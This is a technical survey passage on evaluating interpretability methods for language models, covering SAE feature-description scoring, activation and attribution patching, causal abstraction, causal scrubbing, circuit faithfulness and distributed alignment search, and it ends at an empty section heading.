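A random network can get such scores because it still gives each word its own consistent vector, which an SAE can learn to pick out. Heap and colleagues show easily described features from an untrained model, such as one that is active on "trainers" and another on "papers". To separate such features from more abstract ones, they measured the entropy of each feature's activations over different tokens, which is low when one token accounts for most of them. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones.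 Some features of trained models had both high entropy and a high score, a combination not found in the random networks. An average fuzzing score doesn't show this difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained subject model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On a detection test with 50 active and 50 random inactive excerpts, features from this version averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

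This is less damning than it first appears, because a direction held to a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start can still change considerably. It can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was also free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues ran a stricter version with completely fixed random directions, and a causal test did distinguish these from a normal SAE. They copied feature values from one city's name to another's and checked whether the model changed the city's country but not its language. Fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the normal SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. With the looser 0.8 limit, the score matched or exceeded the normal SAE's.

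Paulo and colleagues tested an untrained SAE, and its features scored poorly, with a median fuzzing score of 0.55. Training an SAE therefore makes features easier to describe, even when the subject model is random. Researchers need a control with random model weights to attribute high scores to the subject model, and a control with fixed random directions to attribute them to the learned directions.

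### Scoring by what the direction does

None of these tests measures the direction's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple common property, and its detection score is 0.6. To describe such features, they show the explainer the tokens whose probabilities rise most when they amplify the feature. They then test the description with intervention scoring.

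The procedure starts with 30 prompts, each cut off at the first token where the feature is active. The subject model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each passage and assigns a probability to the description z as a statement of what the passage contains an unusual amount of. The score is

S = E[log p(z | steered text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

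where E is the average over prompts. If the scorer gives "Asia" a probability of 0.02 after a steered passage and 0.005 after the normal one, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. Subtracting the second term matters because a common phrase is more probable than a rare one after any text.

Amplifying a direction strongly enough can make the model repeat a few words whatever the prompt, an effect that is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by how far an intervention shifts the model's distribution over the next token, using the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the normal and steered distributions. For each feature, they search for an amplification that brings this divergence within about 10% of a target. At equal strength, SAE features scored higher than random directions, and real descriptions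 scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that look meaningless from the text that activates them have effects that are easy to describe.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions from active text with two kinds based on output. One of these, VocabProj, needs only a matrix multiplication:

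w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the last residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average.

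They tested each description twice. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the first group had the higher mean activation. This test is lenient because a description that covers only one of a feature's several meanings can pass. In the output test, the subject model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the feature was steered at four strengths, which gave 12 texts. The same was done with two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

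Descriptions from active text did better on the input test, and descriptions from output did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods generally gave the best results on both tests, but the best scores on the output test were only about 66% for residual-stream features and 45% to 50% for features and neurons in the MLPs. If the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't help, a score of 66% means the descriptions helped in about half the cases. The two wrong options also came from unrelated features, so the test shares the weakness of random negatives.

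A feature's input and output descriptions can both be right and still differ. One feature was active on text about business and competition, and it promoted the word "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and complemented each other, as in the "war" example, for 23%. For another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. A single short label therefore often leaves out either what activates a feature or what the feature promotes.

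VocabProj also works on a direction that no known text activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features that appeared dead, meaning that no text in a large corpus activated them, and wrote prompts based on the output descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLPs. For most of the features that activated, the prompt was a single promoted or suppressed token after the start-of-text marker, so many of these features may simply detect rare tokens.

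Output descriptions can fail for the running hypothesis. In it, direction d affects the verb only after an attention head has carried the number to a later position. VocabProj skips those steps and treats d as if it fed directly into the final layer, so "are" and "were" may not appear among its top tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did find that VocabProj works worse in early layers. Amplifying d after "I think" would also be a poor test, because that prompt doesn't yet contain the kind of subject the hypothesis is about.

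### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reversed the question by starting with written concepts, most of which were originally descriptions of SAE features, and measuring how well each method could find a matching direction. The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes responses that contain it, and the subject model's ordinary responses serve as negatives. The detection test also includes hard negatives. To make one, GPT-4o mini finds a word related to the concept that has another sense, then writes a response using the word in that other sense. This is one practical way to obtain the near misses that Delphi's tests lack.

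For steering, the subject model answers ten ordinary instructions while the experimenter amplifies the direction. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), whether it is relevant to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while an answer that strongly expresses the concept but is unreadable scores zero. The experimenter picks the steering strength that scores best on half of the instructions and reports the score on the other half.

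Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAE features did worse on both detection and steering than the difference in means, which is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. But that method had the advantage of labelled examples for each concept, while the SAE features had only automated labels. Their poor results could therefore come from bad directions or bad labels.

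Later work suggests that the labels and the choice of features were a large part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and relabel SAE features. The features then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a standard finetuning method that trains a small number of added weights. This partly restores the case for SAE directions, but it counts against the automated descriptions, since better labels and selection greatly improved the results from the same kind of SAE.

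### Steering strength and fluency

Every score based on steering depends on the steering strength. If the strength is too low, the text barely changes, so even a correct description scores poorly. If it is too high, the model produces gibberish, which can contain enough of the promoted words for a judge to match it to the description. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the description is right.

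Fixing the KL divergence deals with part of this, since it stops one feature from scoring higher merely because the experimenter pushed it harder. But features pushed to the same divergence can still damage the text by different amounts, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues measure divergence on a single next token, and small differences can grow over a continuation of 25 tokens. Their judge also isn't asked about fluency, so a text that just repeats "war" would match a description that mentions war, even though the model had stopped writing sentences.

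AxBench penalises incoherent text, which makes sense for people who want to control a model. But when the score is used to test a description, the penalty can make a correct description look wrong. Suppose a direction does represent Asia, but the model becomes incoherent at any strength that brings Asia into the answer. The direction will score close to zero, even though its description is correct. Reporting the concept and fluency ratings separately at several strengths would show whether a low score came from a missing concept or from incoherent text, which a single combined score can't show.

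Even if the output changes as described and stays fluent, this shows only what the direction can do to the output. The model may not use the direction that way in ordinary runs, as with the plural feature that Solinsky and Pakhomov found at the last token.

### When careful descriptions score badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) compared the automated scores with human judgement as part of the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and checked Delphi's descriptions against five criteria, which included covering most activations, having clear boundaries, being short, and stating any clear effect on the output. Of the 50 descriptions, 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear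 or too long, including one that used 89 words for what a person wrote in 14.

They then built an agent, a language model that could look up activations, write test sentences, steer the model and revise its description. On 27 features, they compared its descriptions with Delphi's and with those of human experts who had similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated descriptions and did the scoring. Besides detection and fuzzing, they used embedding scoring, in which a small model turns the description and the excerpts into vectors. The score reflects how well the similarity between the description's vector and each excerpt's vector separates active from inactive text.

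| Who wrote the descriptions | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer this as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE sets a ceiling on scores. Many features have no clean meaning, so no short description can predict them well. Some of their data fit this explanation. The agent's scores and Delphi's had a correlation of 0.81 across features. The best description scored 91.6% on average for features where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7% where no token accounted for a tenth. There is also independent evidence that SAEs often miss the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, and three of four SAE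 designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them in the more realistic of the two settings tested.

But a ceiling can't explain why the experts scored so far below the other two on the same features, since Delphi's 85% shows that higher scores were possible. The scorer may instead handle detailed descriptions badly, and one example strongly supports this. Delphi's description of feature 1, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Any excerpt that contains "so far" fits both descriptions, and random inactive text will rarely contain the other two phrases. If both descriptions were tested on the same excerpts, nearly all of the difference must come from the scorer's failure to apply the longer rule.

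The embedding scores support the same conclusion, since the experts were less than two points behind on that test, which doesn't require a model to follow the description as a rule. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, human descriptions of 100 features also scored about as well as the explainer's on detection and fuzzing, and higher on simulation (0.36 against 0.29). So people don't write worse descriptions in general. The experts in the later study wrote to a different standard, which included edge cases and effects on the output.

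Feature 7's low score is harder to blame on the scorer. The experts described the feature as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and their description scored 30.5% on detection. With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, a scorer that couldn't apply the description should score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the description pointed to the wrong excerpts. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description was accurate in manual testing, but the experts may have tested only the cases they had in mind.

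About 15% of the features were better described by their effect on the output, and for these the scorer measures the wrong thing. To apply a description of that kind, it has to guess what Gemma would predict next, which is much harder than recognising a pattern in the text. The experts described feature 11 as anticipating a next word related to applications, and their description scored 55% on detection. Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. Intervention scoring would have been a fairer test, but the study didn't include it.

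With detection and fuzzing scores as its goal, the agent seldom used its tool for steering these features, because the results didn't improve those scores. On feature 7 it tested four theories and then rephrased its description 45 times for a gain of 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

Each explanation probably holds for part of the data. SAE quality may well limit the scores of diffuse features, where even the best description does poorly, but the gap between the experts and Delphi seems to come mostly from the scorer. Neither point is settled, because the data cover only 27 features, one SAE and one small scorer model. To test whether the scorer causes the gap, people or a stronger model could apply the experts' descriptions to the same excerpts. If the scores rose to Delphi's level, that would mean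 the descriptions were sound and the scorer had failed, whereas scores still near 58% would mean the experts had misjudged the features.

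## Testing a claimed mechanism with patching

A direction with an accurate description may still play no part in the behaviour being explained, so researchers test its role by patching. The interpretation of the result depends on which inputs they choose, which run they copy activations from and how they measure the output.

### The input pair sets the question

Papers on patching usually call the two inputs clean and corrupted. The model shows the behaviour under study on the clean input and behaves differently on the corrupted input, which is an altered version of the clean one. For the running hypothesis, "The keys near the cabinet" can be the clean input and "The key near the cabinet" the corrupted one.

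A patch can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two inputs. These sentences differ in one word, so a head that detects that a verb comes next does nearly the same thing on both, and copying its output has almost no effect. That helps when studying grammatical number. If the corrupted input were "The key to the old", which calls for a noun, a patch could change the probability of "are" just because the model no longer expected a verb.

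*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which covers multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments change either the correct option's symbol or its content. A component may matter for one change and not the other, because working out the answer and finding its symbol are separate steps.

The choice of corrupted prompt also matters in indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case for patching. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds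 of corrupted prompt. When the corrupted prompt contained three different names, so that none was repeated, one of the heads that help detect repetition ranked second of all 144 heads. The same head dropped out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt merely swapped the two names.

### Restoring and removing

Denoising means running the model on the corrupted input and restoring one activation to its clean value, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Noising means running the model on the clean input and inserting a corrupted activation, which tests whether the clean one was necessary for the behaviour.

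Restoring and corrupting activations can give opposite results. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the subject's number on its own. Restoring one of them brings back "are", but corrupting one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the number. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one makes the answer wrong, and restoring only one doesn't correct it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that both heads are essential or that neither matters.

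In agreement tasks, the corrupted sentence has a correct verb of its own, so a patch from "key" into "keys" both removes plural information and supplies singular information. A patch that only erased the number would make "is" and "are" equally likely, which is already about halfway from one answer to the other. A patching effect of 50% is therefore no evidence that the direction carries a singular signal. The one-dimensional patch that Yao and colleagues made in Pythia-1b moved the preference 71% of the way, which is more than erasing the number would explain.

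### Logit difference and probability

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between the logits of "are" and "is" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it doesn't depend on any other token's score. Two invented patches show how the logit difference can give a different result from the probability of the correct verb.

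| Effect of the patch | Probability of "are" | Probability of "is" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verbs become less likely | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.05 → 0.025 | 2.5 → 2.5 |
| The wrong verb gains | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.001 → 0.04 | 6.9 → 3.2 |

In the first case the probability halves although the odds in favour of the plural haven't changed. In the second, the probability barely changes while those odds fall from 980 to 1 to about 24 to 1. The logit difference is the better measure for a claim about number, but it can stay high when both verbs have become improbable. Reporting the probability as well would show this and takes little extra computation.

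Researchers usually rescale the result so that they can compare it across prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the recovery from a denoising patch as

(patched run − corrupted run) / (clean run − corrupted run)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. A recovery of 0 means that the patch restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour completely. Asiaee clips the values to this range, which makes the statistics simpler but hides patches that overshoot or make matters worse.

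### Backup heads and interaction effects

Restoring a head and corrupting it can have effects of very different sizes. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring the name mover head L9H9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting L9H9 in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th.

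The gap between these figures, −2.281, is an interaction effect. It measures how much the head's contribution depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and calculating it takes four runs:

interaction = (all clean) − (only the head clean) − (all but the head clean) + (all corrupted)

The effect of corrupting a head always equals the effect of restoring it plus this interaction. Restoring L9H9 has a large effect when nothing else supplies the right name, but corrupting it has a small effect when the rest of the model is working normally. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one in a prompt with three different names does almost nothing because there is no repetition to detect. A ranking by restoration alone would therefore leave most of these heads out of the circuit.

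Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly. Otherwise, its possible size grows with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. This helps with the running hypothesis, because agreement prompts differ in a single word. The rankings of heads by restoring and by corrupting correlated at 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, but on IOI with three names they correlated at 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

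Some interactions come from backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The backup head L10H2 had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the researchers ablated the name movers. A small effect on removal is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Three other heads labeled "backup" had about the same effect in both cases, so redundancy with the name movers can't explain their low scores in clean runs. Finding real backups requires removing groups of heads, and 144 heads form too many groups to test them all.

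### Attribution patching

Even single patches are expensive when there are thousands of candidates, because each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one gradient calculation. Let M be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch would make to a. The true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is

∇M · δ

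Here ∇M is the gradient, the slope of M with respect to each coordinate of a. The estimate assumes that this slope stays constant from the original value of a to the patched value.

The gradient estimate can be badly wrong when the output levels off. Suppose that M follows the S-shaped logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and that the patch moves a from 4 to −2. The true effect is −0.86, but the estimate is only −0.11 because the curve is nearly flat at a = 4. A component with a large effect would therefore look unimportant. Solinsky and Pakhomov found this problem when gradient filters missed SAE features that mattered for agreement.

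Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the curvature of the network after the patched component. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the component itself, but the two had almost no correlation (0.04), and correcting an MLP neuron's estimate with its own curvature gave errors above 750%. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

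∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of M. One more backward pass computes Hδ without building the matrix. In the logistic example, correcting with Hδ improves the estimate from −0.11 to −0.41. Splitting the patch into five short steps and correcting each one gives −0.89, close to the true value of −0.86.

The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

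| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the patch moved the activations so far that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, where a random token replaced one of the words, even five steps left most of the error. The correction makes attribution patching a better first filter, but the components that a claim depends on still need real patches.

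Zhang and Wang also give a warning score for unreliable estimates, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. Computing it requires no real patches. In the logistic example, the score is 2.9. One of the IOI heads that detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3, and a single correction moved the head up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

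### Causal abstraction

Patching one component tests one link in an explanation, while causal abstraction tests the whole explanation. The researcher specifies a high-level causal model, which is a small set of variables with a rule for calculating each one, and an alignment that maps each variable to a part of the network. If the explanation is right, changing a variable in the high-level model should lead to the same output as making the corresponding change in the aligned part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed the general theory, which covers activation patching, circuit analysis, SAEs and steering as special cases.

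For the running hypothesis, the high-level model has one internal variable, the subject's number. The sentence determines the number, and the number determines the verb, "are" for plural and "is" for singular. The alignment places the number in the projection on d, at the subject token in layer 8. Each test takes a base and a source sentence, patches along d, and compares the verb the network favours with the one the high-level model gives.

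| Base sentence | Source sentence | Predicted verb | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys near the cabinet | The key near the cabinet | is | d carries too little of the number |
| The key near the cabinet | The keys near the cabinet | are | The mechanism works in one direction only |
| The keys near the cabinet | The dogs near the fence | are | d carries more than number |
| The keys near the cabinet | Behind the trees, the key | is | d responds to any earlier plural noun |

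The share of pairs with the predicted verb is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Huang and colleagues used on groups of neurons. IIA depends heavily on the mix of pairs. If half of the pairs have subjects of the same grammatical number, as in the third row, a direction with no effect still gets an IIA of 50%, provided the model conjugates verbs correctly. Calculating a separate IIA for pairs whose subjects differ in number avoids this.

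IIA also depends on how many units are swapped, so it means little without a description of the swaps. Asiaee simplified a small network that classifies handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped units between inputs in both the original and simplified networks. The best simplification agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

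A high IIA can be misleading because the test compares only final outputs. A high-level model could include a second variable that never affects the verb, such as whether the subject is alive, and any direction that the network ignores would pass the test for that variable. A low IIA may mean that the high-level model is wrong, or that it is right and the researcher looked for the variable in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the method, since someone has to guess which alignments to test. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the alignment through training instead.

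### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), tests a hypothesis by replacing activations with others that are equivalent under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each activation that represents a variable in the hypothesis, it takes the activation from a random input on which that variable has the same value. Activations that are unimportant under the hypothesis can come from any random input. The algorithm then repeats this for whatever feeds into each important activation, so a single run can combine pieces of many inputs.

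Suppose all the sentences in a dataset have the form "The X near the Y". In a run on "The keys near the cabinet", we could replace the subject token's projection on d with the one from "The dogs near the fence", because both subjects are plural. We could replace the rest of the activation at that token with the one from "The child near the lakes". If d carries the subject's number and nothing else at that token affects the verb, the model should still favour "are".

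To test whether an activation carries relevant information about the current input, Redwood Research prefers to replace it with a real activation from a randomly chosen input rather than with zero or an average. Replacing it with zero instead tests whether the model can work without the component, and may also put the model in a state it never reaches in normal operation. Combining real activations from several inputs can also produce an unnatural state.

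The score is the share of performance that remains, where 100% corresponds to the original model's loss (its prediction error) and 0% to the loss after shuffling the correct answers. The researchers first applied the method to a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. A hypothesis about which three heads matter, with details of how two of them work, scored 88%. The same hypothesis with details for all three scored 72%, in a test that mixed up to 51 inputs per run.

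They also tested a common account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by predicting B after "A B … A". The simple version kept only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. The score rose to 86% after they allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens and added more routes for information. The method was useful here because the low score exposed gaps in an explanation that sounded complete. But the final hypothesis permits fewer swaps, so some of the gain may come from an easier test.

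A hypothesis can even get 100% by claiming that every detail of every input matters, which permits no swaps at all. More realistic false hypotheses can pass as well:

- Two properties may always occur together in the dataset. If every plural subject ends in "s", no swap can separate number from spelling. Adding "children" and "mice" would fix this.
- The score is an average over inputs. If scrubbing changes the losses on two inputs from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.5, the average stays the same although the model behaves differently on both.
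- A hypothesis may leave out components that hurt performance, such as the IOI heads that push against the correct name. Scrambling them makes the model better, which can hide the damage from other omissions.
- Replacing two correlated activations independently can reduce random interference between features. The scrubbed model then does better than it should.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He thought few others adopted it partly because it makes explanations look bad. Someone pointed out in reply that it had confirmed explanations of several very small models. An author also admitted being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores. A score of 72% doesn't mean that researchers understand 72% of the mechanism, since one missing step could account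 for nearly all of the loss or almost none of it.

### Circuit faithfulness

Many papers make a weaker claim than a full causal model. They name a circuit, a subset of components and connections, and claim that it carries out the task, without stating what each part represents. To test this, researchers give everything outside the circuit its corrupted value and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

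faithfulness = (circuit run − corrupted run) / (clean run − corrupted run)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo et al., 2026) measured faithfulness in models that take both audio and text. It kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8, which contained 20% of the components in one model and 10% in another. That cutoff is a convention, and MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, avoids it by combining the scores for circuits of many sizes.

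A faithfulness near 1 shows that the circuit can support the behaviour, but the intact model may also rely on other components. Arora and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit and keep the rest, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a similar score, "kill", which divides the effect of patching the circuit by the effect of patching all components.

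These measures often disagree. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 short-story prompts. Their average faithfulness was 1.01. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because neurons outside the circuit may suppress the prediction. Removing the circuit cut the probability of the correct token at least fivefold for 11 prompts. For some of the others, much of the probability remained, so the model had another way to reach the same answer.

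Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so the circuit's kill score would be about 1.3. The heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit works, but they push towards the wrong name by 1.08 when it is corrupted, which shows that a circuit's contribution depends on what surrounds it.

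Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Corrupted values carry evidence for the wrong answer, whereas averages over many inputs are closer to neutral. Suppose that, with averages, the circuit in the example above scores 3.6 and the fully ablated model scores 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9 instead of 0.75. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that such choices substantially change the scores of real circuits. Faithfulness scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same replacement.

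### Chance, selection and guarantees

A good score may also be due to luck or to a long search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all 100 of its random sets. This test is easy to pass, though, because a small random set will often fail to connect the input to the output at all.

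*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), by Claudia Shi, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues, sets stricter standards with three tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given input. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's. If the two are still related, the circuit doesn't contain everything relevant. The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit could lose without a significant change, and corrects for the number of connections tested.

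A circuit can pass the equivalence test even if its outputs aren't similar to the model's. It would pass, for example, if it did much better than the model on half of the inputs and much worse on the other half. The best of many candidate circuits will also look good partly by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* therefore repeats the entire selection procedure on data with exchanged labels and checks whether the real result still stands out. If it does, that rules out one kind of luck, but the circuit may still be neither minimal nor unique.

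Results also vary with the choice of prompts. According to Zhang and Wang, Méloux and colleagues (2026) found that a popular gradient-based method for finding circuits gave unstable results when the prompts or settings changed. A circuit found on one sample therefore needs to be tested on another.

For a fixed claim, it is possible to calculate how many tests are enough. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee uses a standard bound on the error of the average after n tests:

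√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where α is the accepted chance of a larger error. With α at 5%, 100 patches give an IIA a margin of about 14 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points takes 738 patches. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Many check the results as they arrive and stop when the results look good, which makes errors more likely than the formula allows.

Asiaee replaces this bound with intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them and that narrow faster when the scores vary little. With these intervals, 357 patches were enough to establish that a 13-head version of the IOI circuit had an average recovery of at least 0.95, while 2,000 were not enough with simpler intervals. But circuits of 3 to 13 heads all had recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972, so high recovery barely helps to decide which heads belong in the circuit.

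In 2026 Hadad, Katz and Bassan proposed a way to discover circuits with provable guarantees, and Anani and colleagues worked on guarantees of a circuit's stability. A proof or a confidence interval applies only to the inputs, patches and measure it specifies. For example, if every plural subject in the test ends in "s", more data of the same kind will only make the researcher more certain of an ambiguous result.

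### What a successful patch supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the claims in interpretability papers with three levels of causal evidence. The first level, association, corresponds to showing that a direction encodes something. The second, intervention, corresponds to showing that changing the direction affects the output on average. The third, counterfactual, covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case under a change that nobody made.

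Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Changing a layer's activations may change how often the model refuses, but this doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new attacks. Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to circuits. Ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, and a different circuit might pass the same test.

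They argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a single patch. A neural network is deterministic apart from the final sampling of tokens, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the patch and see what would have happened, which no one can do with a patient in a medical trial. The argument is stronger for claims about concepts, because rerunning the prompt shows what the edit did but not that it changed only "number".

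For the running hypothesis, one successful patch supports the claim that replacing the projection on d changed the verb in one sentence. Success on a varied set of pairs supports the broader claim that, in similar sentences, d affects the model's choice of verb as the subject's number would. A slightly different direction might pass all the same tests, so the evidence doesn't single out d.

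## Learning which direction to patch

The tests in the last section need a direction chosen in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by patching along a candidate direction, comparing the model's output with the output the hypothesis predicts, and adjusting the direction to bring the two closer. DAS does well on benchmarks, but recent work attributes its lead on one of them to its training objective.

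### The DAS algorithm

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher starts with a high-level causal model, such as the one in which the subject's number determines the verb, and picks a site (a layer and token position) where the network might store the variable. They also choose k, the number of dimensions to patch. A matrix P represents the subspace. Its k columns are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and they start out random. Training then repeats four steps:

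1. Run the base and source inputs, and record their activations h_b and h_s at the site.
2. Run the base input again with h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) in place of h_b.
3. Compare the output with the token that the high-level model predicts. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of that token.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust P, leaving the subject model's weights as they are.

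In step 2, multiplying by Pᵀ gives the difference between the two activations along each column of P, and multiplying by P turns those values back into a vector. If k is 1, P is a single direction d and the step is an ordinary patch along d. If k is the full width of the activation, the step is whole-state patching.

The direction DAS learns depends on the pairs of inputs used to train it. With "keys" as the base subject and "key" as the source, the loss falls when the patch makes "is" more likely. Adding pairs such as "keys" and "dogs", where the verb should stay the same, makes DAS less likely to learn a direction that carries information beyond number.

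*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as patching in a different coordinate system. DAS learns an invertible transformation that gives each variable its own coordinates and leaves the rest for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The original method requires searching for k by hand. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), replaces that search with a learned mask, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate that sets how much of the source's value to copy.

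In its first two experiments, DAS found subspaces that matched the high-level variable perfectly. One variable was whether two things are equal, and the other was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The entailment subspace could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words, but the equality subspace could not. So a perfect score does not always show what a subspace represents.

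### Directions found without patching

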